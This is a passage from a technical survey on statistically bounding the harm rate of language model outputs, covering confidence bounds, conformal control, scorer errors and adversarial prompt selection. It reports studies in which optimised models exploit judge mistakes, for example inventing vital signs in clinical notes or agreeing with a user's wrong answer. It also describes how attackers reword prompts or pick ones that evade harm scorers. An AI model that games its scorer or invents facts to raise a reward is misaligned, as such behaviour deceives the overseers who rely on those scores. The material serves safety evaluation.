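Long outputs also make the estimate less reliable, because an output's weight is a product with one factor per token. Suppose the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 1, and 1,000 weighted draws carry about as much information as 370 equally weighted ones. Over 1,000 tokens, they carry less information than one such draw, because a few very large weights determine the result. Switching back to the original model after the first few tokens helps because every later factor is then exactly 1. This works well if the first few words determine whether the model refuses, but less well if the harm develops late in a long answer.

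Stronger steering makes the less safe model produce more harmful outputs, but it also moves that model further from the original, which makes the weights more uneven. Angell's group found the smallest errors at the settings their selection procedure chose, not at the strongest steering.

A developer can limit the damage by drawing some whole answers from the original model. If a tenth of the answers come from that model, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents the jump to 20%, but it doesn't make the weapon instructions much easier to find. To find them, the developer should compare estimates from several less safe models made in different ways, such as steering, prompting and fine-tuning. If the estimates disagree, at least one of the models is probably missing a kind of harm.

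### Tightening the budget for sampling error

A cautious developer can set the multiplier λ from an upper bound on the harm rate. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, the 95% upper bound is about 1.69%. Meeting a budget of 0.1% at that rate takes λ ≈ 2.84, compared with 2.31 at the estimated rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1%, the tilted model has a harm rate of about 0.06%, which is stricter than necessary. If none of the 1,000 outputs is harmful, the bound is 0.3% and λ is 1.10, whereas using the estimated rate of zero would set λ to zero.

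Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the same caution to training. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains the model under a stricter limit than the real one:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

Here τ is the limit, and K grows with the confidence required and shrinks as the samples grow. The program then tests the trained model on m prompts that it set aside beforehand. It calculates the upper bound

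average cost + t × standard deviation / √m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the confidence level. If the bound is at or below τ, the program returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

The chance of returning a model that breaks the limit is then at most δ, which the developer chooses. The proof assumes that the test prompts are drawn independently from the prompts the model will receive in use, and that the average cost in the test follows a normal distribution. As with any limit on average cost, the guarantee covers only harm that the cost model measures, and a model that passes can still give some harmful answers.

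With δ = 10%, Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It returned a model every time, and none exceeded the limit. By the arithmetic above, 30 successes put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is just enough to support the promised 10%. In another experiment, they tried five limits on a model with three billion parameters, with one training run each. The models trained with Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest limits, while those trained with HC-RLHF met all five.

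The normal approximation is reasonable for graded harm scores that vary a good deal, but not for rare yes/no harms. With a budget of 0.1%, 4,000 test outputs and δ = 10%, a model passes the t-test if it produces at most two harmful outputs. A model with a true harm rate of 0.11% does so about 19% of the time, nearly twice the 10% that δ allows. If a sample contains no harmful outputs, the standard deviation and the upper bound are both zero, even if the sample has only ten outputs.

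For bounded scores, the paper also offers Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. But using it to show that a model meets a harm budget of 0.1% requires more than a million outputs, even if all of them are harmless. For yes/no scores, an exact binomial bound is valid and requires only about 2,300. A developer who adapts HC-RLHF to rare harms should use the binomial bound.

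### Limiting how far a new model departs from a safe one

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a model p₀ that is already within budget and a new model p₁ trained for better performance. They combine the two as

q(y) = min( p₁(y), b p₀(y) ) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With a small b, q is close to the safe model, and with a large b it is close to the new one. No output can be more than b/Z times as likely as it was under the safe model, so the harm rate can't rise by more than that factor either. Rejection sampling can draw from q without retraining.

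To choose b, the method uses outputs from the safe model and gives each a weight w that corrects for the change to q. It then raises b for as long as

( Σ wᵢc(yᵢ) + w_max ) / ( Σ wᵢ + w_max ) ≤ ε

for a harm score between 0 and 1. The extra w_max in the numerator treats the next, unseen output as if it had the worst possible score and the largest possible weight. This is how the method tightens the budget. If all the weights are equal and no calibration output is harmful, the condition requires at least 1/ε − 1 outputs, or 999 for a budget of 0.1% and almost a million for one in a million. If the largest weight is ten times the average, it requires ten times as many.

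With equal weights, that is a third of what the 3/N rule requires, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. An unlucky set can still produce a model that exceeds the budget.

The guarantee also contains an error term. The expected harm is at most

ε + max(ε, 1 − ε) × d

where d is the expected relative change in b when a different output replaces one of those in the calibration set. With a budget of 0.1% and d = 1%, this comes to about 1.1%, eleven times the budget. For rare harms, b therefore has to be extremely stable before the guarantee means much.

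Prinster and colleagues assume that p₀ is safe, that the developer can calculate both models' probabilities, and that the mix of prompts stays the same. The first assumption is easy to check for common harms. But if a harm is limited to one in a million outputs, checking that p₀ is safe requires the three million test outputs that the developer hoped to avoid.

Their experiments used much looser limits. In one, a program chose training data for a regression model and could break a constraint up to 20% of the time. In another, a 14-million-parameter language model designed sequences resembling biological ones. Without control, the share of its proposals that broke the rules rose above 80%. With that share limited to somewhat above 60%, the model found slightly better sequences than with no limit, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. These results are useful for design problems, but they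 don't show that the method can control rare harms.

### Measuring two larger rates

A developer who rejects every flagged output can bound the harm rate after filtering by measuring two larger rates and multiplying their bounds. Suppose people find no harm in 30,000 outputs from the unfiltered model, which puts its harm rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Suppose the automatic checker also flags all of 300 outputs that people judged harmful, which puts its miss rate below 1% with the same confidence. The harm rate after filtering is then below about one in a million. This takes about 30,000 outputs instead of the three million needed to test the filtered model directly, but the confidence falls to about 90% because either bound could be wrong.

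A less safe version of the model is the obvious source of the 300 harmful outputs, but these must resemble the real model's harmful outputs, or the measured miss rate will be misleading. The calculation gives a weaker bound for the tilt, which at λ ≈ 4.6 keeps one flagged output in a hundred by design. This roughly doubles the bound to two in a million.

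## What happens when the harm score is wrong or the prompts change

The earlier bound on harm after filtering is the product of two measured rates, the model's harm rate and the checker's miss rate. Both can change after the developer measures them. Optimising against a harm score can make the outputs that the score misjudges more common, and different prompts can raise both rates at once. Average, per-output and tail limits share this weakness because each constrains a score on some set of prompts.

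### Harm that the scorer misses

Suppose 1% of the reference model's outputs are harmful, and a yes/no scorer misses one harmful output in twenty. The missed ones make up 0.05% of all outputs. They score 0, like safe outputs, so the tilt gives them a weight of exp(0) = 1 whatever λ is, and truncation keeps them too. If the scorer raises no false alarms, the true harm rate under the tilt is

(0.0005 + 0.0095 exp(−λ)) / (0.9905 + 0.0095 exp(−λ))

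The true harm rate falls towards 0.0505% as λ grows, but never below it. A developer who relies on this scorer measures a harm rate of 0.95% before tilting. If they tilt until the measured rate is 0.1%, the true rate is 0.15%. With a budget of 0.01%, the true rate is 0.06%, six times what they intended.

The floor is much higher on prompts that usually get harmful answers, because harmful outputs that the score misses make up a larger share of the outputs that pass. The table shows the harm rate after truncation.

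| Harm rate before | 5% of harm missed | 30% of harm missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.30% |
| 10% | 0.55% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 23% |
| 99% | 83% | 97% |

On a prompt where 99% of the model's answers are harmful, redrawing until one passes usually returns a harmful answer that the scorer missed. Refusing after a set number of rejections works better. If the scorer misses 5% of harmful answers, a program that refuses after the first rejection gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, and one that refuses after three rejections does so 14% of the time.

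A 30% miss rate is realistic for a scorer that judges unfinished answers. Einbinder and colleagues' token filter uses a network to estimate the chance that an answer will end safely. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network missed between 22% and 47% of unsafe answers, depending on the dataset and the part of the answer. A judge that reads the whole answer has an easier task but still makes mistakes. When the group checked 280 of their judge's labels by hand, they agreed with 256.

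Testing a model with the same scorer used to limit its harm can't reveal the harm that scorer misses. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) used one classifier both to block outputs and to evaluate the system, and acknowledges that the metrics therefore miss any harm that the filter misses. After truncation, such a test gives a harm rate of exactly zero, however much harm gets through. Measuring the missed harm requires human reviewers or a second scorer that makes different mistakes.

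### When optimisation favours the scorer's mistakes

If harm scores can't go below zero and the objective contains no reward, the tilt makes missed outputs only slightly more likely. The factor exp(−λc) never exceeds 1, so no output becomes more than 1/Z times as likely. In the example above, that is an increase of less than 1%.

A reward for helpfulness removes this protection and makes over-optimisation possible. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes the typical sign of over-optimisation as a score that rises while performance on an independent measure falls. An answer that complies with a dangerous request may well get a higher reward than a refusal, and if the scorer misses the harm, nothing offsets that reward. Suppose missed harmful outputs get two points more reward than safe ones, with β = 0.5. The tilt multiplies their odds by exp(4), or about 55,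 and their share rises from 0.05% to about 2.7%, which is higher than the 1% harm rate the developer started with. Raising λ further doesn't help, because the harm score it multiplies is zero for these outputs.

A filter has the same problem if the program then ranks the outputs that pass. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a program that draws N outputs, discards those that a safety model flags, and returns the remaining one with the highest reward. In the paper's example, 1% of draws are unsafe outputs that pass the filter and earn more reward than any safe output. The program then returns an unsafe output 63% of the time with N = 100 and 99% of the time with N = 500. If such outputs make up 0.05% of draws, the program returns an unsafe output 1% of the time with N = 20, which cancels the benefit of the filter. This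 is the worst case, since the unsafe outputs that pass may not outrank every safe one. In the paper's experiments with language models, they outranked every safe output more often as N grew.

Staying close to the reference model only partly protects against scoring errors. Wahi points out that a small change can concentrate probability on a scoring error near the starting point. For example, raising the share of missed harm from 0.05% to 1% takes a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats, less than it took earlier to cap harm and needless refusals together. Wachi and colleagues prove that ranking can add only a limited amount to the missed harm if a related measure, the chi-squared divergence from the filtered reference model, is limited. This limit can't remove harm that has already passed the filter.

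If the scorer rates every output too low by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change, as Wahi notes, and neither does the tilt at a given λ. This error matters only when the budget is fixed, as explained earlier. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), over-optimisation arises mainly from errors among the highest-reward outputs. Results can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows. For a harm score, the corresponding errors are among the outputs rated safest.

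### Finding the mistakes before they spread

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) measured over-optimisation in a case where they could calculate the tilt exactly. A language model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and it could output only the correct answer or the user's. Before tilting, the model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Tilting it towards the scores of a judge that rewards agreement with the user raised the error rate to 37.7%. The tilting involved no training, so the whole increase came from the faulty score.

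Next they replaced the judge's score with the correct one on a sample of answers. Drawing that sample from the original model barely helped. After 256 labels the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of the draws were correct answers and the judge's damaging mistakes were on incorrect ones. The group's own method, envelope sampling, starts from the model tilted by the faulty score and gives extra weight to its rarer outputs, to cover any output that a plausible correction of the score could make common. With 256 labels from this method, the error rate fell to 2.1%. Finding all 116 distinct answers took about 450 draws, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

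The second experiment was closer to real use. A four-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a judge scored them for completeness. The judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, even if the model had invented them. Dandapanthula and colleagues had another model revise the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, and then trained the note-writer against the revised judge.

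| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The completeness score rose in both cases, so it gave no warning. The quality ratings came from a stronger language model, not from physicians. Eight notes is a very small sample, although the results are averages over three training runs. The theory behind the method assumes that the judge is fairly close to the truth, which a developer usually can't verify.

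Still, the lesson carries over to harm scores. In the example with a helpfulness reward, people labelling outputs find a harmful output that the scorer missed in about one of every 2,000 from the reference model, but in about one of every 37 from the optimised model. A developer should therefore check the scorer on the outputs that optimisation has made common, preferably before releasing the model.

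### How errors shift the tilt and the threshold

Einbinder and colleagues compare the two methods by how far a scoring error can move the resulting distribution. They measure this by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of outputs. Their results concern next-token probabilities, but the same algebra applies to whole outputs.

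Suppose every score is wrong by at most η. Each tilted weight is then wrong by a factor between exp(−λη) and exp(λη). After rescaling, the distribution moves by at most

tanh(λη/2)

With λ = 2.31 and η = 0.1, that is 11.5%. The shift is this large only if the errors favour a group of outputs with about 44% of the probability and count against all the others. Errors that favour rare outputs move much less probability, but they can still matter a great deal for safety. If harmful outputs score 0.1 too low and safe ones 0.1 too high, the odds of harm rise by a factor of exp(0.462), or 1.59. A harm rate of 0.1% becomes 0.16%, which puts the model well over budget even though the distribution has moved by only 0.06 percentage points.

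With a threshold, an error matters only if it moves an output across the line. Let A be the share of outputs that the threshold should accept, M₊ the share that it accepts by a margin of η or less, and M₋ the share that it rejects by such a margin. The largest possible shift is the greater of

M₊ / A and M₋ / (A − M₊ + M₋)

In the drain example, a threshold of 0.5 barely allows the caustic cleaner. If the scorer rates the cleaner 0.01 too high, the threshold removes it and the distribution moves by 8.2%. An error of that size moves the tilt with λ = 1.17 by at most 0.6%. With a threshold of 0.75, no output scores within 0.2 of the threshold, so errors of up to 0.2 don't change the distribution, while the same errors could move the tilt by up to 11.7%. A threshold is therefore more robust than the tilt when few outputs score near it, and less robust when many do.

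### The noise test

Einbinder's group tested robustness in practice by adding random noise to the estimated chance of a safe ending at each token. They compared their filter with controlled decoding, the token-level tilt. The table gives the percentage of harmless answers, with noise in multiples of the estimates' ordinary spread.

| | No noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, filter | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
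| HH-RLHF, tilt | 90.5 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, filter | 93.5 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, tilt | 79.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails, filter | 92.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| BeaverTails, tilt | 88.5 | 88.5 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

The filter did better than the tilt in 14 of the 15 comparisons, the exception being BeaverTails at a noise level of 1. But noise affected the filter less than the tilt only on HH-RLHF. Between no noise and the highest level, the filter lost 6 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and 3 on BeaverTails, while the tilt lost 0 and 1.5.

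The filter's initial lead may be partly due to how the group matched the two methods. They chose settings that aimed at a similar level of safety, but the filter holds every token to that level, while the tilt only has to reach it on average. They also ran the tilt only at λ = 0.2. At that strength, even an error of 1 in every estimate could move the next-token probabilities by no more than 10%, so the test can't show how noise affects a strong tilt.

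The standard errors imply that each reported result is based on only about 200 prompts, so several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The same Llama-3.1-8B judge labelled the training answers and scored the results, so any harm it fails to detect is missing from both the labels and the scores.

### When two judges disagree about LARA

The evaluation of LARA, the calibrated best-of-N method, shows how much results can depend on the judge. The results reported earlier came from dedicated reward and cost models, whose scores changed with λ as intended. Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers from 1 to 10, and its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed with λ.

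Chittepu's group attributes this to GPT-4o-mini not separating helpfulness from harmlessness. Across all methods and values of λ, its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated models. If a judge merges the two qualities, its ratings would hardly change when a method trades one for the other. The group therefore recommends using the dedicated models to check whether answers meet the budget.

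Part of the measured improvement may instead be over-optimisation. LARA selects answers with a cost model trained on BeaverTails, and the dedicated judges come from the group that released BeaverTails, so the selector and the judges may score harm by a standard that others don't use. GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings did improve as λ rose when the same kind of score was used to steer individual tokens. A tendency to merge the two qualities therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless the token-level methods changed the answers much more than best-of-N did.

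The published results don't show which reading is right. The obvious test is to have people rate the answers at λ = 0 and at the calibrated λ without knowing which is which. Until someone does that, the evidence shows that LARA controls the cost score, but not that it controls harm.

### A user who sends only the dangerous prompts

The second shared assumption is about the prompts. In the earlier example, 1% of prompts get a harmful answer half the time and the rest never do. A single multiplier of about 2.20 lowers the average harm rate to 0.1%, but the dangerous prompts still get a harmful answer 10% of the time.

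The developer can truthfully report an average harm rate of 0.1%, but a user who sends only the dangerous prompts gets harmful answers at a hundred times that rate, or 10%. After ten prompts, that user has a 65% chance of having received at least one harmful answer. The factor of a hundred doesn't depend on the tilt. It would be the same under truncation with a scorer that misses 5% of harm, which would leave a harm rate of 4.8% on the dangerous prompts and 0.048% on average.

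*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) makes the same criticism of fine-tuning methods that limit the average loss of safety.

The average also changes when the mix of prompts does, even if the model stays the same.

| Share of dangerous prompts | Average harm rate at λ = 2.20 | λ needed for an average of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 2.20 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 2.94 |
| 10% | 1% | 4.60 |
| 100% | 10% | 6.91 |

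A change in the mix of prompts matters more when harm is spread unevenly across them. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), harm categories that were rare in training made up 14% of training prompts but 39% of evaluation prompts. After the paper's safety training, models gave harmful responses to 7.5% of the evaluation prompts in those categories and 4.4% of the others. At those rates, moving from the training mix to the evaluation mix raises the average rate of harmful responses only from about 4.8% to 5.6%. The increase is much larger when nearly all the harm comes from a few prompts.

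### What recalibration and caution can repair

If the developer notices the change, recalibrating can bring average harm back to the limit. If only the mix of prompts has changed, the developer can reweight the existing calibration prompts to match the new traffic and solve for λ again. New kinds of prompts require new outputs and labels.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a question-answering model that answers only if its uncertainty is below a threshold. The budget allowed an error rate of 10%. When the prompts were changed to ask for step-by-step reasoning, the old threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%. A new threshold, based on a few hundred labelled examples, reduced it to 6.7%. This is encouraging for common errors, but if the harm rate were 0.1%, a few hundred outputs would usually contain no harmful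 ones. Detecting that such a rate has doubled takes roughly 10,000 labelled outputs, and users receive harmful answers while those labels are being collected.

A conservative multiplier gives some protection before anyone notices a problem. Chittepu's group sets the multiplier λ to its 97.5th percentile over resampled calibration sets, but calls this a heuristic and offers no guarantee. In the traffic example, a calibration set of 2,000 prompts contains about 20 dangerous ones, and a resampled set at the 97.5th percentile contains about 29. This raises the multiplier from 2.20 to 2.60, which keeps average harm within budget until dangerous prompts reach 1.45% of traffic. If their share doubles to 2%, average harm is 0.14%, which is over budget. Resampling also can't account for kinds of prompts missing from the calibration set.

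A budget for each prompt holds even when the mix of prompts changes. In the traffic example, it requires λ = 6.91 on the dangerous prompts and λ = 0 on the others. A user who sends only dangerous prompts then gets harmful outputs at the stated rate of 0.1%. But the developer has to estimate the harm rate of every new prompt. Using one large λ for all prompts avoids this. To guarantee 0.1% on any prompt with a harm rate of up to 99%, λ must be about 11.5. The tilt then keeps only one flagged output in 100,000, which is almost the same as truncation.

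### Prompts chosen by an attacker

An average harm rate over past traffic weights each prompt by how often people sent it, but an attacker can send the worst prompt every time. An average of 0.1% alone still allows up to 0.1% of past traffic to be prompts that always get a harmful answer, or a thousand out of a million prompts a day. If one prompt in a thousand works, an attacker who tries a thousand at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse or share it.

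The attacker may only need to reword a question. In tests by Angell and colleagues, rewording a request often raised the harm rate by several orders of magnitude, even with no attempt to trick the model. High-confidence tests don't solve this problem, because their results apply only if future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. More test data makes the estimate for ordinary users more precise but doesn't help much in estimating the harm rate for someone who searches for exceptions.

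A limit on every output doesn't depend on how often people send each prompt, so it is a better starting point against attackers. But it still relies on the scorer, and attackers can choose prompts that make the scorer fail. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) trained a small classifier on ordinary prompts only to assign prompts to safety categories. Its accuracy was 78.5% on ordinary prompts and 59.1% on adversarial ones. That classifier read prompts instead of answers, so these figures don't translate directly into a miss rate for harmful outputs. Suppose an attack raises a scorer's miss rate from 5% to 40% on a prompt with a 50% harm rate. The harm rate after truncation then rises from 4.8% to 29%.

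With rejection sampling, the developer can detect some attackers by how often the scorer flags their draws. In the traffic example, the scorer flags about 0.5% of draws across all users, but nearly half of the draws for someone who sends only dangerous prompts. A developer can spot that difference within a few prompts and restrict the account. This fails if the attacker has found prompts whose harmful answers the scorer doesn't flag.
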